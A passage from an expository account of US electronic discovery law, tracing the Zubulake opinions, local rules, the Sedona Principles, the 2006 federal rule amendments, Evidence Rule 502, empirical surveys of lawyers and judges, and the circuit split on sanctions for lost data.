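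Scheindlin refused to shift the cost of review. UBS had chosen a lawyer at $410 an hour and paralegals at $170, when cheaper people could have done the work. She compared a backup tape to a locked safe: the parties might share the cost of breaking into it, but once it was open UBS had to produce the contents at its own expense, as it would with any other records. Zubulake's quarter therefore came to about $41,500, or 15 per cent of the projected total.

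### When the duty to preserve begins

The restoration also showed that six monthly tapes and part of a seventh were missing. Zubulake asked for an adverse inference instruction, which would tell jurors that they could assume the lost messages were bad for UBS. In *Zubulake IV*, of October 2003, Scheindlin first had to decide when the bank's duty to keep the messages had begun.

UBS agreed that its duty to preserve evidence had begun by August 2001, when Zubulake complained to the federal agency. Scheindlin dated it to April, when colleagues had started labelling e-mails about Zubulake as privileged, though they copied no lawyer. Chapin also admitted that the possibility of a lawsuit was in the back of his mind. One or two employees' worries would not normally create this duty for a whole firm, but here almost everyone who dealt with Zubulake had expected a lawsuit.

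She held that once a party reasonably expects a suit, it must suspend its routine deletion and impose a litigation hold. The hold covers the files of the "key players", the employees likely to have relevant information, including anything they write afterwards. She did not require companies to keep every e-mail and tape, because a large bank is almost always involved in some lawsuit and could then never delete anything. A company may normally go on recycling tapes that it keeps only for disaster recovery, but it must keep any tape it can identify as holding a key player's files if the information is not available elsewhere.

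UBS had therefore breached its duty, and under New York's federal case law carelessness was enough fault for an adverse inference instruction. But Zubulake also had to show that the lost messages would probably have helped her, and the 68 e-mails gave little reason to think so. Scheindlin refused the instruction, which she called an extreme sanction that often ends a case, but ordered UBS to pay for Zubulake's lawyers to question several witnesses again.

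### What lawyers must supervise

That modest order changed the case, because the new interviews turned up e-mails that UBS had never produced. One employee, Joy Kim, testified that no one had asked for her files. Rose Tong, the human resources employee assigned to Zubulake's case, had told the bank's lawyers that she kept an "archive", but they had not asked what she meant. It was a folder on her own computer. One message from it undercut a senior manager's testimony that he had not known of Zubulake's complaint when he discussed dismissing her, though the timing allowed for an innocent explanation. UBS produced this material almost two years after Zubulake first asked for it.

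Scheindlin responded with *Zubulake V* (Southern District of New York, 2004). She held that a lawyer cannot simply send a litigation hold and trust the client to follow it. The lawyer has to learn how the client stores data, which usually means talking to its computer staff. The lawyer must also speak directly to the key players, repeat the instructions regularly, collect copies of relevant files and make sure that backup tapes are stored safely. She added that a lawyer need not monitor a client "like a parent watching a child".

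By that measure, the lawyers had partly failed, although Scheindlin acknowledged that they had come close to taking these precautions. She held that, by the standards of the time, they had acted reasonably in telling UBS to keep its e-mail. The bank was more at fault, because its employees had deleted messages despite clear instructions. She found the deletions wilful, and in such cases courts presume that the lost material was relevant. This time she granted the instruction, telling the jury that it was "permitted, but not required" to assume that the missing e-mails were unfavourable to UBS.

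The trial ended in 2005. According to Knowledge (XXG), an online copy of Wikipedia, the jury found for Zubulake on both her discrimination and retaliation claims and awarded compensatory and punitive damages. Juries do not give reasons, so no one can tell how much of the verdict came from the instruction and how much from the e-mails her lawyers had recovered.

### How the opinions spread

Scheindlin's opinions did not bind other judges, and she acknowledged this limit. In October 2003 she wrote that litigants were now on notice, "at least in this Court", that they had to preserve key players' backup tapes. Nine months later she wrote more broadly that national standards were developing and that parties were "fully on notice" of their duties.

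This was mostly right. A federal judge in northern California had adopted Judge Scheindlin's approach to costs by November 2003, and judges in Ohio and Pennsylvania were still citing *Zubulake V* in 2024 on how lawyers should supervise clients.

All federal trial courts apply the same civil rules, and Scheindlin had presented her factors as a reading of the proportionality limits already in Rule 26. A judge in California could therefore treat them as an interpretation of a rule that also bound that court. Scheindlin recalled that judges, bar associations and academics had offered little guidance when the case began. A judge with a similar dispute could now follow a complete worked example, including the invoices.

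Lawyers did much to spread the influence of the Zubulake decisions. After *Zubulake V* they travelled the country to lecture companies, speak on panels and calm nervous clients, which the ABA Journal's *Ideas From the Front* (2005) called "The Zubulake Road Show". They had a personal interest, since the opinion concerned their own duties as well as their clients'. Their advice also affected companies that had never been sued in Manhattan. A national company can hardly run separate deletion policies for New York and Ohio, so a cautious lawyer would tell it to follow the strictest standard it was likely to face.

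But a test can spread this way without being good. *Rowe* had done so a year earlier, and by Scheindlin's account it had biased every decision towards the party that held the data. Plaintiffs who had paid under *Rowe* did not get their money back when a better test appeared.

### What a judge's opinions could not do

Judges decide only the disputes that reach them, and this one was unusual. Zubulake earned about $650,000 a year and had a claim worth millions. Securities regulations required UBS to keep its communications for three years, and its backup software had indexed the tapes, so the bank knew whose mail was on each one. Few employers are so well organised. If a clerk had brought a $60,000 claim, restoring and searching the same tapes would have cost nearly three times that amount. Scheindlin wrote that a company should not ordinarily have to pay in such circumstances, and the clerk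 could hardly have afforded to.

A decision also comes after the conduct it judges. UBS recycled three of the missing tapes between October 2001 and February 2002, but Scheindlin did not announce the rule on key players' tapes until October 2003. Because the duty had been "a grey area", she treated the loss of those three as mere negligence, though she judged the loss of Rose Tong's tapes to be gross negligence or worse. Still, a company deciding what to delete in 2001 could not have known how a judge would later see it.

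Higher courts rarely correct such rulings. A party usually cannot appeal a discovery order until the case is over, most cases settle first, and appeal judges give trial judges wide discretion over sanctions. The appeals court above Scheindlin rejected her approach to litigation holds in 2012, in a different case and nearly nine years after *Zubulake IV*. By then, two judges in one courthouse had issued competing tests within about sixteen months, and courts in other regions had disagreed about how much fault a sanction required.

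Nor could a judge make the parties in other cases discuss their data before a quarrel began. That took a rule.

### Texas and the local rules

Texas Rule 196.4, which Marcus dates to 1996, requires a party that wants electronic data to ask for it specifically and say in what form. The other side must produce whatever is reasonably available to it in the ordinary course of business. If a judge orders it to go further, the judge must also order the requesting party to pay the reasonable expenses of any "extraordinary steps". The judge does not weigh factors to decide who pays. Restoring UBS's tapes would almost certainly have counted as an extraordinary step, so in a Texas state court Zubulake would probably have had to pay the whole $166,000 instead of a quarter of it.

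Texas also adopted a rule on the accidental disclosure of privileged documents, which the federal rulemakers could not do on their own. A party that accidentally handed over a privileged document kept the privilege if it claimed the document back within ten days of noticing the mistake.

The first federal districts to adopt local rules on electronic discovery were in Arkansas and Wyoming. Judge John Carroll, the dean of an Alabama law school, described these and later rules in a paper for the Pound Civil Justice Institute's *The Rule(s) of Law* (2006). In Arkansas the parties had to confer early about how to preserve data, what form to hand it over in, the restoration of old tapes and who would pay. Wyoming's rule also required lawyers to learn how their clients' systems worked and to tell the other side if they planned to ask for computer data. New Jersey and Kansas adopted similar requirements.

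Delaware went furthest in organising the process. Each side had to list its main record systems and the people most likely to hold relevant files. It also had to name a "retention coordinator" to oversee preservation and a single "e-discovery liaison" to handle every request. The Middle District of Florida only urged lawyers to use computers as much as possible, for instance by sending written questions on disk as well as on paper.

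By March 2008, 38 of the 94 federal districts were on a law firm's list, cited by Marcus, of courts with local provisions on electronic discovery, though some had issued only forms or guidelines. Maryland's federal court, for example, published a voluntary protocol. Marcus admired its detail but doubted that a national rule could contain so much, since changing one takes at least five years. A court can revise a voluntary protocol whenever its judges agree.

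The local texts mostly agreed that lawyers should find out early what data their clients had and discuss it with each other. This cost little, and few people opposed it. The texts agreed less about who should pay for producing the data. In Delaware the producing party paid unless it could show good cause for sharing the cost, while Texas made the requesting party pay for anything out of the ordinary.

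### The Sedona Principles

The Sedona Conference is a private non-profit institute that brings lawyers, judges and other specialists together to discuss difficult areas of law. In March 2003, one of its working groups published the first version of the Sedona Principles, a set of non-binding recommendations on electronic documents. The Sedona Principles urged lawyers to be specific about the data they wanted and to discuss electronic records early. They treated active files as the ordinary source of evidence and said that the duty to preserve should not normally extend to disaster-recovery tapes.

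Scheindlin cited the Sedona Principles in May, two months after they appeared, to support her distinction between accessible and inaccessible data, though she added that she did not agree with all of them. In July she quoted their advice that judges should approve agreements to return privileged documents disclosed by mistake, and in October she used their position on disaster-recovery tapes as the starting point for her own rule. Carroll counted them among the most widely respected guidelines on the subject. A private group could supply judges with ideas much faster than a rules committee, and judges could take the parts they found persuasive. But people outside the group had no right to be heard on the text, whereas anyone can comment on a proposed federal rule.

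The institute did give critics a platform. Richard Middleton, a plaintiffs' lawyer from Georgia, spoke at its 2004 conference on complex litigation, where Scheindlin also spoke. In *The "Complexities" of Electronic Discovery*, Middleton (2004) opposed any special rules for computer records. He complained that every few years corporate defence lawyers found some part of the legal system too complex and proposed to simplify it at the expense of people who sue.

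Middleton mainly criticized a model rule by Thomas Allman, until recently general counsel of the chemical company BASF. Like the Texas rule, it limited a party's duty to data reasonably available in the ordinary course of business. It also let companies keep deleting data in good faith unless a judge ordered them to stop, and made such an order hard to obtain. Middleton pointed out that a company decides for itself what its ordinary course of business is. According to a newspaper report he cited, Philip Morris purged its entire e-mail system every three weeks. As Middleton understood it, Allman had accepted at the Fordham conference that messages purged this way would count as inaccessible, that the person suing might have to pay to recover them, and that the company could still avoid sanctions.

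## What the 2006 amendments said and what they changed

The amendments that took effect on 1 December 2006 put much of this work into the national rules. The civil rules committee adopted the distinction Scheindlin had relied on between data that is easy to reach and data that is hard to reach, and the early meeting between lawyers that Arkansas and Wyoming had tried first. It left out the Texas requirement that a party asking for an extraordinary search must pay for it. The committee changed six rules and one official form, mostly by adding a few sentences to each.

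Suppose the farmer from the earlier example, who blames a weedkiller for a ruined wheat crop, sues the manufacturer in January 2007. The manufacturer has e-mail on a live server, a database of laboratory tests, monthly backup tapes, and a customer complaints system that it retired in 2001 and can no longer run. The farmer has a laptop with spraying records and several years of e-mail.

### The early conference

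Since 1993 the rules had required the lawyers to meet and plan discovery before it began. The amended Rule 26(f) also required them to discuss how to preserve evidence, any issue about electronic information (including the form in which to hand it over), and what to do if someone produced a privileged document by mistake.

The meeting must take place before the judge issues a scheduling order, normally within about four months of the start of the suit. Within two weeks after the meeting, each side must tell the other what electronic information it may use to support its case. The lawyers also report to the judge, who can include their agreements in the order.

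According to *Four Years Later* (Borden, McCarroll and colleagues, 2011), lawyers had often ignored discovery until the other side had answered the complaint and tried to have the case dismissed. The manufacturer's lawyer now must find out within weeks what the retired complaints system held and whether anyone is still recording over the tapes.

Nobody has to agree to anything at the meeting, though a judge can penalise a lawyer who will not take part in good faith. Marcus pointed out that preparation helps. If the farmer's lawyer rejects a fair and informed proposal, the judge will probably side with the manufacturer. If the lawyer instead tells the manufacturer to do whatever it likes, the manufacturer is unlikely to get into trouble later for doing what it proposed.

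*Electronically Stored Information* (Withers, 2006) describes a dispute from early 2006 that such a meeting might have prevented. A securities analyst who had lost his job was suing two companies he used to cover. He proposed an agreed order on preserving e-mail, which the defence rejected. The defence then offered to agree on a list of search terms, which he rejected. Judge James Francis, who had written the *Rowe* factors, thought the first refusal might have been "shortsighted" and called the second a "missed opportunity". He denied the analyst's request for a preservation order as premature, but made the defence answer a questionnaire about how it managed its records, and ordered a search with selected terms as an interim step.

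### The form of production

The farmer asks for the laboratory's test results. Under the amended Rule 34, the farmer's lawyer no longer has to argue that a database is a "document", because electronically stored information is now its own category. The lawyer can also specify the form of the data. This matters because the manufacturer could print the database as thousands of pages of codes that nobody can sort, while a spreadsheet with a key to the codes would let the farmer's expert find the wheat trials in an afternoon.

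The manufacturer may object to the form requested. If the farmer does not name one, the manufacturer can hand over the data either as it ordinarily keeps it or in another reasonably usable form. It need do so only once unless a judge orders otherwise. The committee modelled this on an older provision that stopped parties from dumping boxes of disorganised paper on each other. Before 2006, lawyers had often fought over metadata, the information a computer keeps about a file, such as who last changed it and when. These disputes cost less before the search than after it, so the committee put the form of production on the agenda of the early conference.

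Two smaller changes attracted less notice. Instead of answering a written question, a party may give the other side access to its data if the other side can find the answer there just as easily. A party may also ask to "test" or "sample" electronic information, which the earlier rule explicitly allowed only for physical objects. Marcus wondered whether lawyers would use this change to demand access to their opponents' computers, although the Committee Note warns that it creates no routine right to such access.

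### Data that is hard to reach

The manufacturer does not want to search its backup tapes or rebuild the complaints system. Rule 26(b)(2) already let judges refuse discovery that cost more than it was worth. Withers explains that this rule suited tapes badly because it assumed the judge knew, or could estimate, what the evidence was worth. Someone may have to pay to restore a tape before anyone can tell whether it holds anything relevant. Old systems raise the same problem. Withers used to ask his audiences who still had 5¼-inch floppy disks at home or at work. Some people always did, but few of them knew how they would read one.

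The committee responded with a two-tier rule. A party searches its accessible sources first and need not produce data from sources that are "not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost" unless a judge orders it to. If the other side contests this, the party holding the data must show the burden or cost, and the judge may still order production if the requesting party shows good cause.

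| Step | Who acts | What that side must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manufacturer | Identify the sources it has not searched because of the burden or cost |
| 2 | Farmer | Try to reach an agreement, and if that fails ask the judge to order a search |
| 3 | Manufacturer | Show that the burden or cost makes the source not reasonably accessible |
| 4 | Farmer | Show good cause for searching it anyway |
| 5 | Judge | Decide, and set any conditions, such as limits on the search or a shared bill |

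The first step was new. Until then, as the committee told the Judicial Conference, parties did not produce information that was difficult to reach, and the other side might never learn that it existed. UBS had produced 100 pages of e-mail and insisted that its production was complete.

The text of the rule does not define good cause, but the Committee Note suggests seven considerations, including how specific the request is, whether the same information is easier to get elsewhere, and what resources the parties have. Most of them resemble the factors in *Zubulake*. Suppose rebuilding the complaints system would cost $90,000 and the farmer is claiming $200,000. If the manufacturer's live files already include most of the old complaints, the judge will probably refuse to order the rebuild. If the live files begin in 2002, and the farmer needs to prove the company knew of the danger to wheat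 before then, the judge might order the manufacturer to recover a single year of complaints and make the farmer pay part of the bill.

Scheindlin's test sorted data by the kind of storage, so a backup tape was inaccessible because it was a backup tape. The committee instead made burden and cost the test, and mentioned tapes only as an example under the technology of the time. Once cheap software can search a tape, the tape becomes accessible without any amendment to the rule. The drawback is that a company first decides for itself what is too expensive to search. Borden and colleagues, who practise at a law firm and admire the amendments, concede that the wording might seem to invite mischief. They think the threat of a hearing, at which the company must prove its claim, keeps it in check, but that depends on the other side being able to afford the hearing.

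Calling a source inaccessible does not give a company permission to destroy it. The manufacturer may have to keep the tapes for years in case the judge orders a search. A separate 2006 amendment, the safe harbor, gave companies limited protection from sanctions when they lost data through the routine, good-faith operation of their systems.

### Claiming back a privileged document

Suppose the manufacturer hands over 40,000 e-mails and its lawyers miss one in which a chemist asks the company's lawyer about the risk of being sued over wheat. Under the amended Rule 26(b)(5), the manufacturer can notify the farmer's lawyer and explain why it considers the message privileged. The farmer's lawyer must then return it, destroy it or lock it away, must try to retrieve any copy already passed on, and may not use it until the privilege claim is resolved. The lawyer may give the message to the judge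 and ask for a ruling on the claim.

The public hardly commented on this amendment, but four members of the Standing Committee voted against it. They feared that a party would wait until late in the case and then claim back a key document to disrupt the other side. The majority replied that a party who waited on purpose would risk losing the privilege.

The procedure did not settle whether the client had already lost its privilege through the mistake, and courts disagreed. A few held that any disclosure forfeited the privilege, while most looked at how careful the lawyers had been. The farmer and the manufacturer could agree to return each other's documents, but their agreement did not bind a second farmer suing the same company in another court. Because a mistake could still forfeit the privilege, lawyers kept reading every document.

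The rulemakers could not resolve this without Congress. In January 2006 the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, James Sensenbrenner, asked the judiciary to draft a rule. The evidence rules committee wrote one and put it out for public comment, and the Judicial Conference sent it to Congress in September 2007. The Senate passed it the following February and the House in September. President Bush signed it on 19 September 2008, and Evidence Rule 502 took effect at once.

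That was 32 months after Sensenbrenner's request, only four months longer than the electronic filing rule took. The judiciary used 20 of those months and Congress used 12. The rule took almost eight years if counted from October 2000, when the civil rules committee first listed accidental loss of privilege among the problems it might address.

Under Rule 502, a party that accidentally discloses a privileged document keeps the privilege if it took reasonable care beforehand and acted promptly once it learned of the mistake. A deliberate disclosure forfeits the privilege for other documents on the same subject only if fairness requires the court to consider them together with the disclosed one. Under paragraph (d), a federal judge can order that disclosure in the case before the court does not forfeit the privilege, however careless the lawyers were, and this order binds every other federal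 and state court.

The third part is the most powerful, and it shows why Congress's involvement was more than a formality. A rule of federal procedure could not have controlled how a state judge treated the manufacturer's e-mail. With a paragraph (d) order in place, the manufacturer could in principle hand over its files after a quick computer search instead of paying lawyers to read them all.

Few litigants used this option at first. When the rule was eighteen months old, Lee and Withers (2010), in *Survey of United States Magistrate Judges*, asked magistrate judges how often they had entered such an order. About 8 per cent said frequently and 34 per cent said never. Clawback agreements, under which documents produced by mistake are returned, were more common, and 56 per cent of the judges saw them sometimes or frequently. Hardly anyone used a "quick peek", in which a party opens its files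 to the other side before checking them for privilege.

### What the committee chose to leave open

In his 2008 talk Marcus listed five characteristics of the amendments that might help other rulemakers. They encourage the parties to agree on such matters as the form of production, since the parties know their own case. They provide for a judge to supervise and decide whatever the parties cannot agree on. They avoid detailed directives, because rulemakers know little about individual cases and possibly even less about how technology will develop. They push the parties to deal with electronic data early, before avoidable disasters happen. They are pragmatic, in that neither side has a "right" to receive a fixed quantity of discovery or to stop after producing one.

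The amendments did not give lawyers the exact instructions that some had asked the committee for in 2000. The approach depends on lawyers and judges doing their part, and by 2010 many were not. When Lee and Withers asked the magistrate judges whether the lawyers in their electronic discovery cases seemed knowledgeable and conscientious about the subject, about 43 per cent agreed and 33 per cent disagreed. Many judges also made little use of their own powers. About three-quarters rarely or never set deadlines for electronic discovery tasks in their scheduling orders, and 60 per cent rarely or never included provisions on preserving data. Four in ten rarely or never received the lawyers' report on their early meeting before holding the scheduling conference.

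The committee had also hoped to prevent local rules from varying between districts. In 2008 more than a third of the federal districts still had some local provisions. But many state courts modelled their rules on the federal ones, which Marcus took as a sign that the amendments could not be worse than having no rules. State courts may also have followed the federal rules because lawyers who work in both systems prefer a single set of rules.

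### What the surveys found

The best evidence on how the amendments worked comes from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. In 2009 it surveyed lawyers whose civil cases had closed in the last three months of 2008, and about 47 per cent replied. *National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey* (Lee and Willging 2009) reported the first results.

Electronic discovery was less common and less troublesome than the hearings had suggested. In cases with any discovery, 36 per cent of lawyers reported a request for electronic information. Where there was a request, 72 per cent of plaintiffs' lawyers and 78 per cent of defendants' lawyers reported no dispute about it. Between 7 and 11 per cent of cases with discovery had an electronic dispute, depending on which side's lawyers were reporting. This supports what Carol Hansen Posegate told the committee in 2004, that the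 typical docket held only a few huge cases.

Requests also often went in both directions. Among plaintiffs' lawyers whose cases involved electronic discovery, 41 per cent said their client had both asked for data and handed it over.

*The Effectiveness of the 2006 Rules Amendments* (Lee, 2010) then used the survey to compare how many lawyers had discussed electronic information at the planning conference in cases filed before and after 1 December 2006. It counted only cases with a request for such information.

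| | Filed before the amendments | Filed after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs' lawyers | 46.6% | 54.9% | +8.3 points |
| Defendants' lawyers | 41.7% | 53.8% | +12.1 points |

The increase was statistically significant, but almost half the lawyers still did not report having a discussion that the rules called for. The Center's researchers heard from one plaintiffs' lawyer who reported having "never met an attorney who wants to get into the electronic issues" at these meetings.

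The comparison is weak, however, because the Center chose only cases that closed in a single quarter. Cases filed before December 2006 must therefore have lasted at least 22 months, while those filed later can have lasted at most 25, so the older group is skewed toward slow cases. Slow cases may well be larger or more bitter, which would give lawyers more reason to discuss electronic data early. If so, the survey understates the effect of the amendments.

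The comparison has other flaws. Lawyers in the older cases more often said that they could not recall, which would make the increase look larger than it was. Some cases filed in the autumn of 2006 must have had their planning conference after the new rule took effect, which would make the increase look smaller. There was also no comparison group. Lawyers were reading *Zubulake* and attending seminars during these years, so discussions might have become more common without any amendment. The true effect could be much larger or smaller than eight to twelve points.

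Lawyers who discussed electronic data early were more likely to have a dispute about it later. Plaintiffs' lawyers reported disputes in 31 per cent of cases with an early discussion and 21 per cent of those without one. For defendants' lawyers, the figures were 30 and 10 per cent. Lee suggested that early discussions might provoke disputes, or that lawyers might raise the subject when they already expect trouble. The second explanation seems more likely, though the survey cannot rule out the first.

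Lee reports the Center's estimate that each type of dispute over electronic data raised a party's total costs by 10 per cent, after allowing for the stakes, the length of the case and other factors. If the farmer and the manufacturer fought about the burden of the search, the old complaints system and lost e-mail, each would pay roughly 30 per cent more than in a similar case without those disputes. Part of the increase may reflect hostility between the parties, which is hard to measure and raises costs in other ways.

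It is uncertain whether disputes became rarer after 2006. Lee cites the law firm Fulbright & Jaworski's yearly surveys of company lawyers. The share reporting that a court had dealt with an electronic discovery issue fell from 58 per cent in 2006 to 56 per cent in 2007 and about a third in 2008. The firm partly credited the amendments, but it had not asked respondents for reasons, and the share barely changed in the first year under the new rules.

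### Plaintiffs, defendants and judges

The American Bar Association's litigation section, the American College of Trial Lawyers and the National Employment Lawyers Association asked their members whether the amendments provided for "efficient and cost-effective" discovery of electronic information. Lee compiled the answers.

| Who answered | No | Some of the time | Most of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
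| Bar Association, plaintiffs' lawyers | 18.0% | 48.7% | 33.3% |
| Bar Association, defendants' lawyers | 45.7% | 47.9% | 6.4% |
| Bar Association, lawyers for both sides | 36.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% |
| Trial Lawyers, plaintiffs' lawyers | 25.7% | 53.4% | 20.9% |
| Trial Lawyers, defendants' lawyers | 37.5% | 53.4% | 9.1% |
| Employment Lawyers, plaintiffs' lawyers | 20.7% | 49.7% | 29.6% |

The split is unsurprising, since defendants usually hold more data and pay to search it. Lawyers who represent both sides have less reason to favour either, yet they answered much like defence lawyers. But these surveys recorded only the opinions of people who chose to reply. NELA, the employment lawyers' group, heard from 296 of the 2,156 members it wrote to. Large companies complained most. In 2007, 35 per cent of company lawyers at businesses with revenue above $1 billion told Fulbright & Jaworski that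 the new rules had made federal lawsuits harder to handle, compared with 2 per cent at those below $100 million.

The magistrate judges were kinder to the amendments. Lee and Withers invited 594 of them to answer and heard from 87.

| Amendment | Frequently effective | Sometimes effective | Rarely or never effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early conference and scheduling order, in limiting cost | 9.1% | 54.5% | 16.9% |
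| Two-tier rule, in limiting cost | 22.1% | 33.8% | 26.0% |
| Form of production, in avoiding or resolving disputes | 15.6% | 36.4% | 18.2% |
| Claiming back privileged documents, in avoiding or resolving disputes | 15.6% | 48.1% | 33.8% |

The remaining judges had no experience of the rule or gave no opinion. Lee and Withers rate the early conference as the most effective change. Few judges thought it useless, which supports that rating, but it was also the change that the fewest judges called frequently effective. On a separate question, 61 per cent said it had reduced the number of disputes they had to decide. Most also thought it had made the parties more cooperative. Lee and Withers give that share as 70.5 per cent, and Borden and colleagues repeat the figure, but its two parts, 13 and 67.5, add up to 80.5.

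Only 22 per cent of the judges agreed that electronic discovery cases generally ended at a cost proportionate to the stakes, but more than half the lawyers in the Center's survey thought the cost of discovery in their own case was about right. Both groups may be correct, because the Center asked about all kinds of cases, most of which had no electronic dispute, while magistrate judges mostly see cases in which the lawyers are already in dispute.

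Later surveys could not fix the before-and-after comparison. The Center sent a survey on the early stages of litigation to almost 10,000 lawyers in cases that closed between July and September 2011, and 36 per cent replied, according to a synopsis at the bookseller Blackwell's. By then any case filed before the amendments would have been more than four and a half years old. The *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel Regarding Discovery, Electronic Discovery, Litigation Practices* (2019), from the Bolch Judicial Institute at Duke University's law school, repeated many of the 2009 questions but received 91 replies, too few for any conclusion.

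### The predicted abuses

At the 2005 hearings, opponents warned that companies would exploit the two-tier rule by redesigning their systems to make most of their data inaccessible. Supporters replied that no sensible company would do this, since it needs the data to run its business. As protection, the committee had specified that a source counted as inaccessible only if the company itself found it hard to use for every purpose, and that a company could still face sanctions for putting data out of reach because an opponent might want it. But a company that moved old e-mail to tape to save money would break no rule, and an outsider could hardly tell whether it had done so to save money or to keep the e-mail from an opponent.

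In 2008 Marcus called it "quite important" to learn whether this warning, or a similar one about faster deletion, had come true. He did not know of any measurement. The Center's survey came closest a year later. About 9 per cent of plaintiffs' lawyers and 8 per cent of defendants' lawyers with electronic discovery reported a dispute over a source that either party had called not reasonably accessible. Those figures measure how often the argument came up in litigation, and they would stay low if companies hid data successfully or if opponents could not afford to argue. Testing the prediction would have required comparing how companies stored their records before and after 2006.

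The news reports that Marcus collected show interest in both deleting e-mail and keeping it. In 2006 a new service offered e-mails that deleted themselves after a set time. A year later, insurers were asking businesses how robust their e-mail retention policies were before setting premiums.

Nearly 46 per cent of the magistrate judges thought that disputes over lost or destroyed evidence had increased in the previous five years, and 9 per cent thought they had decreased. The increase could mean companies were deleting more, but lawyers had also learned to look for missing e-mail, and there was far more e-mail to lose.

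## Sanctions for lost data before 2015

When a party has lost evidence it should have kept, the judge's mildest sanction is to make it pay for the other side's extra work, such as questioning witnesses again, as Scheindlin first ordered UBS to do. The judge can also bar the party from using certain evidence or raising certain defences. An adverse inference instruction is harsher, particularly if it requires jurors to assume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to that party instead of merely allowing them to. The harshest sanctions are dismissing a plaintiff's claim and entering a default judgment, which means that the defendant loses without a trial.

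Rule 37 lists penalties for a party that disobeys a discovery order. Without such an order, judges can still rely on their inherent power, the authority any court has to manage its own cases.

*Sanctions for E-Discovery Violations*, which Dan Willoughby and Rose Hunter Jones of the law firm King & Spalding prepared for a 2010 conference on civil litigation, traces the first sanction for lost computer data to 1984. That year, a California court entered a default judgment against the retailer General Nutrition for destroying its inventory records after a supplier had sued. By 2010, monetary sanctions had ranged from $250.50 to $8.8 million. A judge in Texas punished Toshiba for withholding source code by taking away two of its chances to reject jurors and limiting its closing argument to a third of its opponent's time.

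Few people objected to harsh penalties for parties that destroyed evidence on purpose. Courts disagreed about how to treat careless parties, especially about whether carelessness could justify an adverse inference instruction.

### Late e-mails in *Residential Funding*

The leading case for the strict view was *Residential Funding Corporation v. DeGeorge Financial Corp*, a contract dispute that centered on events in late 1998. Cabranes (2002) wrote the opinion for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

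DeGeorge asked for e-mails in April 2001. Residential Funding hired an outside firm to read its backup tapes, missed several deadlines, and in late August produced 158 e-mails, none of them from October to December 1998. It sent DeGeorge the tapes three days before the trial was due to begin, and at first would not answer technical questions about them. Within four days, DeGeorge's technicians had found 950,000 e-mails on the tapes for November and December. They managed to print 4,000 during the trial. Thirty of those were relevant, and none seemed to hurt Residential Funding.

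DeGeorge asked the trial judge, Janet Bond Arterton, to tell jurors to presume that the missing e-mails would have disproved Residential Funding's case. She refused because she saw no bad faith or gross negligence, though she did see signs of "purposeful[] sluggishness." The jury awarded Residential Funding $96.4 million.

The appeals court held that she had applied the wrong test. A party seeking the instruction must show that its opponent had a duty to keep or produce the evidence, that the opponent was at fault, and that the evidence would probably have helped the party seeking the instruction. Ordinary negligence is enough for fault. The court sent the case back for a new hearing, but said the verdict should stand unless getting the e-mails late had harmed DeGeorge's case.

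If a party destroyed evidence in bad faith, jurors could infer from that alone that the evidence was damaging to that party. Gross negligence sometimes supported the same inference. If the loss resulted from ordinary negligence, the party seeking an adverse-inference instruction needed other evidence of what the lost material contained. Zubulake had none in 2003, so Scheindlin refused her first request for the instruction.

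The court quoted James Francis, the magistrate judge who later wrote the *Rowe* factors. Francis had argued in 1991 that it makes little difference to the victim whether an opponent destroyed evidence on purpose or by accident. He reasoned that someone has to bear the risk that the missing evidence was important, and it should be the person who lost it.

The older justification for instructing jurors to draw an adverse inference is that people who shred a memo to keep it out of court probably know it is damaging. On this reasoning, negligence is a poor basis for the instruction, because recording over a tape by mistake reveals nothing about what was on it, and jurors told to assume the worst may decide the case on a false assumption. But the other side may have lost its best evidence through no fault of its own, and an order to pay costs will not replace it. The disagreement over negligence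 was largely about whether judges should use the instruction to compensate the other side or only to let jurors draw a conclusion from the loss.

### How the circuits divided

The United States has twelve regional federal circuits, each with an appeals court whose rulings bind the trial judges below it. *Rule 37(e): The New Law of Electronic Spoliation* (2015) lists the circuits that accepted negligence as grounds for sanctions in at least some circumstances. Willoughby and Jones summarise the positions of several others.

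| Circuit | States include | Fault needed for an adverse inference |
|---|---|---|
| First | Massachusetts | Negligence could be enough |
| Second | New York, Connecticut | Negligence could be enough |
| Fourth | Virginia, Maryland | Deliberate conduct, though not necessarily bad faith |
| Fifth | Texas, Louisiana | Bad faith |
| Sixth | Ohio, Michigan | Negligence could be enough |
| Seventh | Illinois | Bad faith |
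| Eighth | Minnesota | Intent to suppress the truth |
| Ninth | California | Negligence could be enough |
| Eleventh | Florida, Georgia | Bad faith |

The District of Columbia's appeals court had accepted negligence at least once. The decisions also don't fit neatly into the table's categories. The Fourth Circuit usually required deliberate conduct, but in 2001 it upheld the dismissal of a claim against General Motors because the company could no longer examine the car at the centre of the case. The loss may have been only careless, but the court held that extraordinary harm to the other side can justify dismissal without bad faith.

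Most federal courts applied federal law to sanctions for lost evidence, so state law made little difference. The Sixth Circuit followed state law until 2009, when it switched to federal law. If the weedkiller manufacturer accidentally recorded over a tape after the farmer had threatened to sue, it risked an adverse inference instruction in a federal court in Manhattan but not in one in Houston.

### The 2006 safe harbor

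The civil rules committee had tried to address part of this problem in the 2006 amendments. Large organisations told it that they recycled hundreds of backup tapes every two or three weeks, and that even a short pause could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The committee's first draft protected a party only if it had taken reasonable steps to keep the data once it knew, or should have known, that the data mattered. The committee also asked the public whether sanctions should instead require recklessness or intent, and then settled on a standard between the two proposals.

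Under the final rule, a judge could not impose sanctions "under these rules" for data lost through the "routine, good-faith operation" of a computer system unless the circumstances were exceptional.

The Committee Note, reproduced in *Notes on 2006 amendments to FRCP 37(f) (now 37(e))*, defines routine operation as the way a system is generally designed and programmed to meet technical and business needs, including overwriting that nobody specifically ordered. Arnold & Porter's *Use Caution in Relying on the Safe Harbor* (2006) warned the law firm's clients that opponents might dispute whether a loss was routine whenever a person had contributed to it.

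Good faith was the harder condition. According to the Note, a party with a duty to preserve information may have to interrupt a system's routine operation, and may not let the system keep running in order to destroy information that the party should keep. The Note gave little further guidance on good faith and did not specify which circumstances were exceptional.

Suppose the weedkiller manufacturer records over each monthly tape after three months, and the farmer's lawyer threatens to sue on 1 March 2007. When the manufacturer records over its October tape in January, it has no reason to expect a suit and so no duty to keep the tape. A judge would have no ground for sanctions even without the safe harbor. In April it records over the January tape because its lawyers forgot to tell the computer staff about the threatened suit. By then it has a duty to keep the tape, and the farmer will argue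 that a company acting in good faith would have stopped the recycling.

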